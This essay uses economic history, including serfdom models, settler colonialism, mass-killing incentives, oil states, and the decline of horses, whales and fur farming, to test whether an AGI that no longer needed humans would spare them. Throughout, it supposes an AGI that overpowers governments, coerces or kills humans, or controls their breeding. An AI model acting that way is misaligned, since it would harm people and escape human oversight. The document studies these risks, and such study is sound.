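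If every hour counts equally, exploitation accounts for about 99 percent of the total. With 100 insects per square meter, its share would still be about 60 percent, counting an hour of an insect's life as heavily as an hour of a chicken's. Many people doubt that insects suffer, and giving insects less weight for that reason would raise exploitation's share. The share is large because farmers keep animals for their whole lives, while a bird that hits a window usually dies quickly.

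The same method gives almost no weight to the disappearance of wildlife. When people turn a forest into a field, the animals living there may starve for a few days or weeks, but most of the loss is animals that are never born, which a count of suffering leaves out. The count might even fall, since wild animals often lead hard lives. Similarly, if an AGI killed all humans painlessly in their sleep, this would add eight billion to a count of deaths and one to a count of extinct species, but nothing to a count of suffering.

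Humans have caused most animal suffering by using the animals, which supports Nesov on the risk that an AGI would keep humans in misery. The record is less reassuring about extinction, because humans have driven many species extinct without having any use for them.

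## Human groups wanted for their labor and groups in the way on their land

Like animals, some conquered peoples were wanted for their labor and others were in the way on their land. Spain wanted silver from the Andes and needed people to mine it. From 1573 until 1812, it made more than 200 Indigenous communities send a seventh of their adult men to the mines at Potosí and Huancavelica. Many died there, but the authorities had some reason to keep the villages going, since they raised the next miners. English settlers in North America mostly wanted farmland. They had their own families, servants and later African slaves to work it, so the people already living there were in the way.

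Nesov says that conquered peoples were treated badly because they were useful. If that were the whole explanation, peoples whom nobody wanted as workers should have fared better than the miners of Potosí.

### Scarce workers and free land

The Dutch ethnologist Herman Nieboer, in *Slavery as an Industrial System* (1900), argued that people force others to work where land is open to anyone, but don't need to where a few people own all the land, since everyone else has to work for them anyway. The economist Evsey Domar later came up with the same idea independently and turned it into a simple model in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969).

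Suppose any family can clear a plot and grow 10 sacks of grain a year. No family will work for a landowner for less than 10 sacks, and each family he hires adds only 10 sacks to his harvest, so he has nothing left. Giving the landowners all the land doesn't help them much, because they compete for workers and bid the wage back up to nearly 10 sacks. But if the government forbids the peasants to leave, a landowner can take 5 sacks from each family and leave it the other 5. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work can't all exist together, though any two can.

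Domar's main case is Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. Moscow spent about half of the sixteenth century at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden, and paid its soldiers with estates because it couldn't raise enough in taxes. Its conquest of the Volga valley also opened up better soil, and many peasants left the center of the country. The new landowners competed for those who remained, and the state gradually took away the peasants' right to move. Domar notes that Russian serfs stayed alive and multiplied while working for themselves half the time or less, so their labor must have been worth much more than their keep.

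He also worked out when an owner motivated by profit would free his slaves. He would do so only if

Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws

where Pf and Ps are what a free worker and a slave produce, Wf is the free worker's wage and Ws is the cost of keeping the slave. If a free worker produces 12 sacks and a slave 10, while the wage is 9 sacks and a slave's keep is 5, freeing the slave gains the owner 2 sacks and loses him 4. But if the population grows until the wage falls to 5.5 sacks, the owner still gains 2 and loses only half a sack. Slaves in such a crowded country become free, in Domar's words, "provided they stay poor". The owners would have become no kinder.

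The model has large gaps, as Domar admitted. The northern American colonies had plenty of free land but became a region of family farms with few slaves. After the Black Death reached England in 1348, workers became scarce, yet serfdom did not return. Domar wondered whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need fewer workers than crops, but he found that English wool exports fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400. He suggested instead that the landowners had been too divided to get what they wanted from the government. His model doesn't explain what governments decide, so it can't predict serfdom from the amount of free land alone.

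### Guns and somewhere else to go

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, explain why a shortage of workers can make them either more or less free. In their model, a worker accepts a job only if it is at least as good as refusing it. The employer can raise the pay, or he can make refusal worse by spending money on what they call "guns", including any means of threatening people. If refusing is worth 10 units to a worker and threats reduce that to 4, the employer can fill the job on much worse terms. Coerced workers also work harder in the model, so an employer who wants more effort has more reason to threaten them.

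When workers are scarce, their output sells for a higher price, so employers gain more by forcing them to produce it. This is roughly Domar's effect. But scarcity also gives workers better alternatives, which makes coercion less worthwhile. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that a fall in the number of workers increases coercion only if it raises the price of output by more than it improves the workers' alternatives. They also find that scarcity makes buying guns less attractive to employers who must do so before they know whether they will find workers to coerce.

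According to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, several historians had already argued that English serfdom declined because peasants could leave for vacant farms or town workshops after the Black Death. The historian Robert Brenner rejected any explanation based on population, because workers became scarcer in both halves of Europe but serfdom declined in the west and grew in much of the east.

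The best test comes from Bohemia, where politics varied less. Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* uses data on 11,349 serf villages there from 1757. On balance, lords used more coercion where there was more land per worker. The effect was much larger when the calculation included animal labor, and it weakened as land became more plentiful. A later version by Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021) reached the same conclusion. The finding suggests that lords who already have power over people use more of it when those people's work is worth more, but a study of one serf society can't explain why other societies had no serfs. *The economics of slavery in eighteenth century Cape Colony* notes that historians have also applied the Nieboer–Domar account to large parts of Africa, though other scholars dispute it.

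All this supports Nesov on exploitation. An AGI that had no use for human work would have no reason to force people to work. An AGI that needed workers for a while would be a worse master than most, because a serf's best protection was a neighboring lord or a town that would take him in, and people would have nowhere to go if one AGI controlled everything.

### Settlers who wanted only the land

In *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), the Australian historian Patrick Wolfe argued that settlers want territory above all, so they try to make the people already living on it disappear as a people, while slave owners want their slaves to multiply. He saw this difference in American rules about race. Anyone with an African ancestor counted as black, and the child of an enslaved mother added to her owner's wealth. But Native Americans with white ancestors counted as less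 Indian, and fewer Indians meant fewer claims to land.

The populations diverged, as one would expect from Wolfe's account. Traders brought roughly 390,000 Africans to what became the United States, and by 1860 nearly four million people were enslaved there. The Native population of the same territory was probably several million before Europeans arrived, but the 1900 census counted only 237,000. Disease caused most of the Native deaths, so the difference doesn't measure what the settlers intended.

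Usefulness gave enslaved people little protection where owners could easily buy replacements. Traders landed about 2.3 million Africans in the British Caribbean, but only about 670,000 enslaved people were alive there at emancipation in 1834. Until Britain abolished the slave trade, many sugar planters found it cheaper to work people to death and buy others than to raise enslaved children.

Wolfe's account of elimination includes more than killing. Governments also drove people across the frontier, broke up their shared land into private plots, and took their children away to schools that tried to make them white. Reservations kept people alive on land that settlers didn't yet want, much as Greenblatt imagines AIs keeping humans in shelters. But in some places, Wolfe's distinction between groups wanted for their labor and groups in the way on their land doesn't fit well. The owners of cattle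 stations in northern Australia had taken the land from Aboriginal people, and they depended on Aboriginal stockmen for decades.

### California after 1846

California is one of the places where settlers wanted both Indians' labor and their land. Mexican ranchers relied on Indian workers before the United States seized the territory in 1846. In the summer of 1848, the military governor reported that about 4,000 men were digging for gold, more than half of them Indians, many working for white employers. The non-Indian population then grew from about 14,000 to 380,000 by 1860. The newcomers could do the digging themselves, and they regarded Indians as competitors for the gold. Mining and ranching also ruined the streams and meadows that fed Indian villages. When hungry Indians took cattle, settlers often attacked the nearest village, whether or not anyone there had taken any.

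In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley estimates that California's Indian population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870. He counts at least 9,492 and perhaps 16,094 killings by non-Indians up to 1873, equal to between 8 and 13 percent of the decline. Disease, hunger and a fall in births account for most of the rest, but people who had lost their food supply and were hiding in the hills were more likely to fall ill and less likely to raise children. The state raised about $1.5 million for militia campaigns against Indians, and the federal government later repaid much of it.

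Demand for Indian labor continued. A state law of 1850 let white people take custody of Indian children and make them work, and it let courts hire out Indians convicted of vagrancy. Estimates of the number of people trapped in such arrangements range from about 10,000 to 20,000. Some raiders killed the adults in a village, whom they saw as obstacles, and sold the children, so they committed both of the harms that Wolfe separates in the same raid.

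The law gave Indians almost no protection, because the act of 1850 also barred courts from convicting a white man on an Indian's testimony. Federal agents had negotiated 18 treaties that set land aside for Indians, but in 1852 the Senate refused to ratify any of them.

### The Highland Clearances

In the Scottish Highlands, landowners evicted tenants because sheep paid better. The best-known evictions took place on the Sutherland estate, which removed roughly 6,000 to 10,000 people from its inland valleys between about 1807 and 1821. Karl Marx claimed in *Capital* that 131,000 sheep had replaced 15,000 people there, but later historians generally put the number of people lower.

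The county's population still rose slightly, from 23,629 in 1811 to 23,840 in 1821. The estate moved most of the tenants to small plots on the coast and expected them to take up fishing, which many of them knew nothing about. Its agents pulled down or burned houses so that families couldn't come back. One of these agents, Patrick Sellar, was tried and acquitted in 1816 over deaths during the evictions.

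On the west coast and in the islands, landlords at first wanted their tenants to stay. They were making a great deal of money from kelp, seaweed that tenants gathered and burned to produce alkali for soap and glass, and the work needed many people. When Highlanders began leaving for America, landlords supported the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which required more room and food for each passenger. Its official purpose was to protect passengers, but it also raised the fare beyond what many tenants could afford. Then the price of kelp fell from about £20 a ton around 1810 to less than £5 in the 1830s, and landlords who had tried to keep their tenants began paying for them to emigrate. In 1851 John Gordon of Cluny shipped about 1,700 tenants from his islands to Quebec, some of them by force.

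While these landlords needed workers, they behaved as Domar's model predicts and got the state to make it harder for tenants to leave. Once they no longer needed workers, the tenants were free to leave and were soon forced to.

Highland landlords and Californian settlers both wanted land without its inhabitants, but the landlords evicted people, while the settlers often killed them. The landlords already had legal title, so they could clear a valley with a court order. Killing the tenants would have gained them nothing more and might have got them hanged. In the rule for when an AI spares humans, the landlords faced a much higher C, the cost of getting rid of people by killing them, and some of them probably had a higher V as well. This protection came largely from a state stronger than the landlords, not from the tenants' being useless, and an AGI that had overpowered every government would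 face no such state.

### When killing pays

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, ask when rulers gain by killing civilians they could otherwise govern. In their model, two groups, one of which starts in power, each decide whether to fight and how hard. The group that ends up in power then decides whether to reduce the other group's numbers by killing. The model treats driving people out of the country the same way as killing them.

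Rulers have to share some public money with the opposition, and they keep a larger share when there are fewer opponents. But killing people also reduces production, which leaves less money to divide. Rulers therefore gain more from killing when their income comes from natural resources than when it comes from people's work.

A simplified formula shows how these effects combine. The rulers' income is

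(R + tN) × (1 − s × O/N)

where R is the income from natural resources, N is the population, O is the number of people in the opposition group, and t is what the state can collect from each person's work. The number s lies between 0 and 1 and says how closely the opposition's share has to follow its size.

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, 4 million belong to the opposition group. The regime considers killing or expelling 2 million of them.

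| Country | R | t | s | Rulers' income before | Rulers' income after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Much oil, unproductive workers | $10 billion | $200 | 0.5 | $9.60 billion | $10.15 billion |
| Little oil | $1 billion | $200 | 0.5 | $2.40 billion | $2.28 billion |
| Much oil, productive workers | $10 billion | $1,000 | 0.5 | $16.00 billion | $15.75 billion |
| Much oil, little duty to share it | $10 billion | $200 | 0.1 | $11.52 billion | $11.31 billion |

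Only the regime in the first row gains. The last row illustrates that a regime that can get away with giving its opponents almost nothing has no financial reason to kill them, but outside pressure to share more fairly may give it one. In an earlier draft, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) warned that forcing a bad regime to treat a minority better could fuel massacres for this reason.

The threat of a massacre after a war also affects how hard each group fights. If only the larger group would kill after winning, the smaller one fights harder to prevent that. When the two groups are similar in size, either both would kill or neither would, and if both would, both fight harder.

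The draft reports mass killings in 50 of 152 civil wars from 1960 to 2000 and in none of 23 wars between states. In the model, the difference arises because people across a border have no claim on the winner's budget. The draft also discusses Darfur in western Sudan, where government-backed militias began killing civilians in 2003. Sudan was becoming a significant oil producer, its workers were poor, and elections seemed to be coming. Between 70,000 and 400,000 people died, and another 1.8 million of the region's 6.5 million people lost their homes.

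The published paper tests the model on data about countries and individual ethnic groups, and confirms that oil, gas and diamonds make mass killing more likely. The data on ethnic groups are especially useful because they can show whom a regime attacks as well as which countries turn violent. The draft also found that autocracy, which earlier researchers had linked to mass killing, no longer predicted it reliably after better statistical controls. But the draft counted only about 50 episodes since the Second World War, and oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than any particular size.

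The formula gives mixed results for a society with AGI. If machines did all the work, t would be close to zero and nearly all income would behave like oil income. If the law then gave every human an equal share of that income, a ruler who controlled the machines and cared only about money would gain from every death. If humans had no enforceable claim to anything, s would be zero and the ruler would gain nothing by killing them. The second result is not very reassuring, because the formula leaves out the land people occupy and the food they eat. Settlers killed Californian Indians even though the Indians had hardly any claim on the state's budget.

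### Killings that wasted workers

Some mass killing is not done for gain. Frank Chalk and Kurt Jonassohn, in *The History and Sociology of Genocide* (1990), sort genocides by four motives: to remove a real or potential threat, to spread terror among enemies, to acquire wealth, or to put a belief or ideology into practice. They found the first three throughout the history of empires and thought that ideology had become the main motive in the twentieth century.

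Nazi Germany needed workers badly and killed them in enormous numbers. In February 1942, an official responsible for labor complained that 3.9 million Soviet prisoners had been available and only 1.1 million were left. Most of the others had died of hunger, cold and disease in German camps or been shot. In November 1943, the SS shot about 42,000 Jewish forced laborers around Lublin in two days, although many of them were making goods for the war. The leaders of the Jewish ghetto in Łódź tried to make its workshops indispensable to the Germans. The ghetto outlasted every other large ghetto in occupied Poland, but the Germans emptied it in August 1944 and sent most of the remaining people to Auschwitz.

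The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, killed many of the country's few doctors, teachers and engineers. They also starved the farm workers their economy depended on. Between a fifth and a quarter of the population died.

Greed played a part even in these cases. Germans took Jewish homes and businesses, and the Nazi leadership wanted Eastern Europe for its farmland. But greed can't explain why a state at war shot its own munitions workers. Many of the killers believed that their victims were dangerous, and such a belief can be just as deadly when it is false. These cases count against premise 3 of the argument from need, which holds that little harm follows where there is no need, because they include some of the largest killings in history and the killers harmed their own material interests.

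They are also fairly unusual because the killers gained so little. Most conquerors wanted work, land or loot, so premise 1 holds up well for human victims if "need" is read broadly. But the same history undermines the comfort Nesov draws from humanity's uselessness. Californian Indians became less useful as the newcomers multiplied, and Hebridean tenants became useless when kelp lost its value. Neither group was left in peace on its land. The tenants survived because evicting them was enough and they could be sent to Canada.

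### Rulers who don't need their people

Two works from 2025 argue that being unneeded would be dangerous for humans even if nobody wanted to get rid of them. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AGI to oil. Governments and companies now invest in people's health and education partly because they depend on what people produce. A state that lives off oil has less reason to invest in its people, and one that lived off AGI would have even less. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies and states serve human interests partly because they can't run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces these people, the pressure to serve human interests weakens. Humans could lose control without any AI rebelling, and losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in others.

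Research on oil states gives this idea some support. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that, among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Ross suggested that their rulers could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing dependence on resources did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. If they are right, oil made countries less democratic only once rulers collected the money themselves, as the comparison with AGI would predict.

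Less democracy doesn't always mean neglect, but Equatorial Guinea fits the theory very well. It became one of the richest countries in Africa per person after oil production began in the 1990s, yet Human Rights Watch found that in some years its government spent only 2 or 3 percent of its budget on health and about as little on education. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it used the money for public services and a national savings fund.

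The Gulf monarchies are harder to explain. Citizens make up only about a tenth of the population of the United Arab Emirates, and the economy could probably run without most of their work. They have free health care and schooling and good chances of a well-paid government job. Foreign workers build the towers and clean the houses. Under the sponsorship system common in the Gulf, many have needed their employer's permission to change jobs, a restriction similar to those imposed by the landowners Domar described. In these countries, the people whose work the economy depends on are worse off than many of those whose work it doesn't, as one would expect from Nesov's view of usefulness.

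But Gulf rulers still depend on their citizens as soldiers, police and officials, and have to worry about revolt. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits. A ruler whose soldiers and police were machines would have much less to fear from protesters, and would need some other reason to care about citizens' welfare.

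## What happened to animals and people when the need for them ended

No ruler has yet had an army of machines, but people have often stopped needing animals and workers they once depended on. If need causes harm, harm should fall when need does. These cases therefore test premise 3 of the argument from need, the claim that little harm occurs without need.

### Horses after the tractor

The number of horses and mules in the United States peaked at more than 25 million in 1920, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*, just as engines began to replace them. Ford had released the Model T twelve years earlier, and cars took work from horses in towns, but most horses worked on farms, where the tractor mattered more. American farmers had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and nearly 4.7 million in 1954. By then, tractors outnumbered horses and mules, as Southeast AgNet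 (2026) reports from the farm census.

The number of horses and mules on US farms fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to less than 3.4 million in 1958, a loss of 87 percent (Csorba 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, US Department of Agriculture). In the first 20 years, owners seem to have let the herd shrink mainly by breeding fewer replacements. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper article from the 1920s, reported that mares had about half as many foals in 1924 as in 1918, and that only 11 percent of farm horses were under four years old. If horses live for 20 years and the number of foals halves, the population halves within 20 years without anyone killing a horse early. The population actually fell by 44 percent between 1920 and 1940.

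Slaughter became much more important after that. In 1940, federally inspected plants turned 18,700 horses and mules into animal food, equal to 6 percent of that year's fall in numbers. In 1952 they processed more than 357,000, and by 1956 the number processed equaled 49 percent of the annual fall. Most of the meat went into dog and cat food. Csorba's percentages overstate the share of dying horses that ended up in these plants, because foals replaced some of the dead, which made the net fall smaller than the number of deaths.

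A horse had as much meat on it in 1910 as in 1950, but a farmer who needed it for plowing would pay more than a pet food company would. The average price of a farm horse was already falling before the war, from $105.85 in 1910–14 to $84.40 in 1939, according to The Twentieth Century's *1938* (2013). Once farmers no longer needed horses for plowing, horses became cheap enough to use for pet food. Growing their feed also took about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland around 1915, so a farmer who bought a tractor could sell crops that his team would have eaten.

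Many of the remaining horses and mules belonged to farmers who couldn't afford a tractor, especially those with a few acres of cotton or tobacco in the South. About two thirds of the farms that used horses or mules in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days, and 15 percent of the animals did no work or only carried riders. Their number reached a low of about 3 million around 1960. Estimates for recent years range from under 7 million to more than 10 million, and people keep most of these horses for riding, racing, showing or company.

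In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that horses survived because a few remained useful and some people loved them. They add that even fewer would be left if people could buy artificial horses that were cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride. Losing more than 80 percent of its people would be the worst thing that ever happened to humanity. They conclude, as they do from the treatment of hens, that human survival would depend on whether the AI cared about humans.

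The recovery in horse numbers after 1960 supports what they say about affection. Their description of the decline as a massive upsurge in death fits the 1940s and 1950s better than the two decades before. Owners also decided how many foals to breed and grew the food for them, whereas people have children without anyone's permission. Unless people had come to rely on its machines for food, an AGI that lost interest in them would not reduce their numbers the way farmers reduced the number of horses. It would have to take their land, interfere with births or kill them.

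### Whales after kerosene

In the first half of the nineteenth century, whalers supplied much of the oil that Americans burned in their lamps. Kerosene became a cheap replacement after drillers struck oil in Pennsylvania in 1859. The American whaling fleet shrank from more than 700 ships in 1846 to a few dozen by the early 1900s. But people kept hunting whales after they no longer needed the oil for lamps.

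*Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that the whaling industry killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999. That was more than people had killed in all earlier years, according to Quartz's *The ruthless efficiency of industrial whaling has finally been quantified*. Whalers killed as many sperm whales between 1900 and mid-1962 as in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined. They also killed 379,000 blue whales, and about 10,000 of the species are left, according to Boston Magazine's *New Bedford Scientist*.

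Whaling revived partly because it became easier. Men in rowing boats had mostly ignored blue and fin whales, which swim fast and usually sink when they die. Steam-powered boats with harpoon cannons could catch them, and crews learned to pump air into the carcasses to keep them afloat. Chemists also found a way to harden whale oil into solid fat, which manufacturers used in soap and margarine.

After whales lost one use, people found another for them in making margarine, though margarine makers eventually turned to vegetable oil. An AGI might likewise find a use for humans that nobody has thought of, so Nesov's claim that humanity won't be useful requires more than the disappearance of today's jobs. But an AGI would also be very good at finding substitutes, and we can't tell from the history of whaling whether it would find a new use for humans or a substitute first.

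Soviet whalers went on killing even when they had little use for the catch. They took 534,204 whales, and the Soviet Union left 178,811 of them, about a third, out of its reports to the International Whaling Commission, according to Rocha and colleagues. Soviet citizens ate little whale meat, and crews often stripped off the blubber and dumped the rest. But state planners set production targets and raised them after good years, and crews earned bonuses for exceeding them. The biologist Alfred Berzin, who had worked with the fleets, wrote in a memoir that scientists warned the fisheries minister that no whales would be left for their grandchildren, and that he replied that their grandchildren couldn't remove him from his job.

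The crews wanted their bonuses, so on the broad reading even this slaughter served a material need. But if any paid killing counts, premise 1 becomes almost impossible to refute. On a narrower reading, a killing serves a need only if someone wanted what came from the whale, and many of the Soviet kills then count against premise 3. The harm continued because an organization rewarded people for the catch itself.

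People kept hunting whales on a large scale for more than a century after kerosene began replacing whale oil in lamps. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986. By then, other oils had replaced whale oil in most products, and the larger species were too scarce to support the old fleets. Some populations, including many humpbacks, have since recovered well.

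### Why fur farming collapsed

Fur farming has declined much faster than horse keeping did. Humane World for Animals, which campaigns against the fur trade, estimates that farms killed about 140 million mink, foxes, raccoon dogs, chinchillas and sables in 2014 and 20.5 million in 2024. The number fell from 87 million to 10.8 million in China and from 43.6 million to 7.3 million in Europe. These figures exclude rabbits.

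Campaigners count 30 European countries with full, partial or effective bans on fur farming, according to Infostart's *A prémtenyésztés európai betiltását szorgalmazzák egy budapesti nemzetközi találkozón* (2026). But China, which has no such ban, accounts for nearly two thirds of the global fall in fur farming. Lower exports explain part of China's decline. Faunalytics' *Why The Fur Trade Is Declining In China* reports that the country's exports of fur clothing fell by 61 percent between 2019 and 2022, with an especially sharp drop in sales to Russia.

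Prices also suggest that lost demand mattered more than bans. *The real cost of fur*, a Brussels Times opinion piece in favor of an EU ban, cites the economist Griffin Carpenter's finding that EU fur production fell by 86 percent over a decade and sales revenue by 92 percent. The average pelt therefore brought in about 43 percent less. If bans had made fur scarce while demand stayed the same, its price would have risen.

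Bans on selling fur may work better than bans on producing it because they reduce demand directly. In an older analysis, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy found that production bans in Europe had barely reduced how much fur farmers supplied or customers wanted. By contrast, Canada's yearly seal kill dropped to about a third of its earlier level once the EU outlawed sales of seal fur in 2009. Fashion houses also cited better fake fur as a reason to stop using real fur.

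Disease ended most mink farming in Denmark, once the world's largest producer. In November 2020 the government ordered the killing of all the country's mink, more than 15 million animals, because it feared a mutated coronavirus. Only seven farms remain, and dpa's *Keine Ausnahme von EU-Verbot* (2026) reports that they will close by 2029. The mink were still valuable at the time of the order, but the government treated them as an obstacle because they had become a threat.

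Fur is the best case for premise 3, although some demand for it has survived. Nobody with a warm synthetic coat needs mink, and when buyers lost interest, farmers bred fewer animals and found no other use for them. But the EU banned imports of Russian sable pelts in April 2026 and lifted the ban three months later, after pressure from Italy and Greece, according to The Insider's *EU cancels ban on Russian sable fur* (2026). A sable coat can cost hundreds of thousands of euros, and people who buy one largely for display probably won't stop just because they can afford other ways to keep warm.

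### Meat for people who could do without it

People have mostly eaten more meat as they grew richer, even though richer people can replace it more easily. The average person ate about 23 kilograms of meat in 1961 and 43 kilograms in 2021, according to *Is there an Animal Food Kuznets Curve, and does it matter?* (2025). The world's population also grew to about 2.6 times its 1961 size, so total consumption grew nearly fivefold.

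The paper tests whether consumption of animal products follows a Kuznets curve, rising as people get richer and then falling. In its model, people enjoy eating animal products, though each extra helping adds less pleasure. They also benefit from the nutrition up to a point, after which more meat harms their health. Concern for animals and the environment can make large amounts less attractive too. Consumption can eventually fall in this model, but it doesn't have to, because richer people can afford to spend more on pleasures such as steak.

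Data from 79 countries between 1991 and 2018 show that consumption of animal products peaks at an average income of about $43,000 to $45,000 a year. Between 90 and 95 percent of the incomes in the sample were lower than that, so the evidence for what happens beyond the peak is thin. At the peak, animal products alone supply about as much protein as a person needs. People get about 52 grams a day from them, and health bodies recommend roughly 45 to 56 grams from all sources combined.

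Even when people eat less meat, the number of animals killed may keep rising. A steer yields roughly 250 kilograms of meat and a chicken less than 2. If someone replaces 10 kilograms of beef a year with 8 kilograms of chicken, the number of animals killed to feed them rises from about one every 25 years to more than four a year. Meat counts against premise 3 only on the strict reading of need, because in the broad sense the need for it never ended.

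### Wealth, livelihoods and sympathy

Frank (2008), in *Is there an "animal welfare Kuznets curve"?*, suggested that economic growth might harm animals at first and improve their lives later. He found mixed evidence across farming, laboratories, pets and the fur industry, with some measures past a turning point and others showing no sign of one.

Faunalytics' *Improved Animal Welfare Is Related To Income Equality* summarizes a 2013 study by Morris, which found little evidence that harm to animals rises and then falls as countries get richer, except possibly for pets. In high-income European countries, experiments on animals increased with income, though those on cats and dogs may have begun to level off in the very richest. Equality predicted animal welfare better than wealth did. People in more equal rich countries ate less meat, and their laws protected animals more. But this was a correlation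 between countries, and US states did not show the same link between equality and stricter laws.

People in rich countries keep pets and also experiment on rats, so greater wealth can't be enough to make people kind to animals. It seems to help most where kindness requires people to give up little that they want. American attitudes to wildlife fit this pattern. In 2018, the social scientist Michael Manfredo and his colleagues surveyed about 44,000 Americans. They classed people as having a "domination" outlook if they thought that wildlife exists mainly for humans to use and manage, and as "mutualists" if they saw wild animals as something like members of their own community. About 35 percent were mutualists and 28 percent held the domination view. Most of the others combined the two outlooks, and the rest showed little interest in wildlife. In 19 western states that had also been surveyed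 in 2004, the domination outlook had become less common and mutualism more common.

Manfredo and his colleagues link the change to how people live. As Americans moved to cities and became richer and better educated, fewer of them hunted for food or had to protect livestock. They met animals mostly as pets or in films, which makes it easy to imagine that animals think and feel as people do. States with more urban and educated populations have more mutualists, but the surveys can't prove that the loss of a material need caused the change in outlook.

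This gives Nesov's view some support, because it suggests that people grow fonder of animals they want nothing from. But the sympathy came late for many species, after settlers had shot most of the bison and plowed up much of the prairie. Sympathy has also done little for animals that people still use. American farms slaughtered more than nine billion chickens in the year of the survey.

### Britain gives up the slave trade

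Slavery in the British Empire ended while planters still wanted slaves, though historians once doubted this. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the British sugar colonies were already in decline when Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807. He wrote that their soil was wearing out, they produced more sugar than they could sell, and British industrialists had begun to resent the protected market that kept sugar expensive. In his view, moral campaigners succeeded because slavery no longer served the most powerful economic interests.

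Seymour Drescher disputed the decline in *Econocide* (1977), whose title presents abolition as economic suicide. He used trade figures to argue that the slave colonies were as valuable as ever and still had new land to plant. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, side with him and call the decline thesis discredited. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. The West Indian colonies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in 1803–07, while Parliament was moving toward abolition.

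Williams also argued that profits from slavery helped pay for the Industrial Revolution. Historians still debate that claim, but it doesn't affect whether Britain gave up something it wanted.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that in its campaign against the slave trade Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease, and 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Patrols, diplomacy and courts accounted for only 0.05 percent a year, and compensation to slave owners for 0.09 percent. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up, including 0.55 percent for the slave trade and its supplies and 0.54 percent for exports to the West Indies. Their listed losses add up to 1.95 percent, not 1.78. The difference equals the 0.17 percent listed for lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the supplies sold to slave traders. The true loss also depends on how much British merchants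 could earn by using their ships and money elsewhere.

Christiano thinks an AI might give up a billionth of its resources to spare humans. By Kaufmann and Pape's estimate, Britain gave up about 18 million times that fraction, mostly for the benefit of foreigners. Even a much smaller loss would be far more than a billionth.

Kaufmann and Pape attribute the British campaign mainly to Protestant Dissenters, who saw the slave trade as one of many corruptions in their own society and wanted to reform all of them, rather than to sympathy for African suffering alone. Governments gave way partly because they needed the Dissenters' support at home. The Dissenters' motive resembles the pride in being good that Byrnes hopes to build into an AGI, but politicians who ignored the abolitionists could also lose power. Conviction still seems to have mattered in its own right. According to Marginal Revolution's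 *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Gwee and Tan found that ideology was the dominant factor in parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols.

Enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain by resisting it. Tens of thousands joined a rising in Jamaica in 1831–32, and in 1833 Parliament passed the act that freed about 800,000 people in the British colonies. Parliament granted £20 million to compensate their owners but gave the freed people nothing, and it made most of them keep working for their former masters as "apprentices" until 1838. Planters later brought in more than 400,000 indentured laborers from India, and British mills kept buying cotton picked by American slaves. The British were willing to give up a great deal to end slavery in their colonies, but they went on using coerced labor in other forms.

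### The outcomes compared

Some of these cases had more than one outcome, and in two of them the need never ended in the broad sense.

| Case | What changed | Outcome | Bearing on premise 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farm horses | Tractors replaced their labor | Numbers collapsed, and pet food became a new use | Mixed: hard labor ended, but many died for a lesser use |
| Whales | Kerosene replaced lamp oil | Whalers found new uses, then numbers collapsed | Against, if the loss of one use is supposed to bring safety |
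| Fur animals | Buyers lost interest | Most of the harm ended, because farmers bred fewer | For |
| Farm animals | Rich people could easily live without meat | Harm grew | Against on the strict reading, no test on the broad one |
| American wildlife | Fewer people lived from the land | Sympathy grew, though often after numbers had collapsed | For, with a long delay |
| Slaves in British colonies | Opposition to slavery grew while planters still wanted labor | Harm ended while the need remained | No test, but the case shows that need doesn't have to decide the outcome |

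The evidence from fur offers humans only limited reassurance. Farmers can prevent mink from suffering by not breeding them, but an AGI couldn't spare humans that way because they already exist. The horses alive in 1940 are a closer comparison, since they too already existed when their work disappeared. Some grew old on small farms, and others became dog food because a buyer offered a few dollars for them.

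Horses are also the only animals in the table whose numbers grew again because people enjoyed keeping them. Riders and breeders chose which horses would have foals, favoring those that were fast, handsome or easy to handle. An AGI that kept humans for its own enjoyment might similarly choose which humans had children, based on the traits it liked.

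## Killing predators and pests that got in the way

Some farmers let their old horses graze when there was no more work for them, because keeping them alive did little harm. Farmers had no use for wolves either, but wolves ate their sheep and cattle, so farmers killed them. People who kill predators and pests are mostly protecting food or income, so on the broad reading of need, these killings support premise 1 of the argument from need. But being useless to people didn't protect the wolves. If anything, it made killing them easier, because few people stood to lose anything when they were gone.

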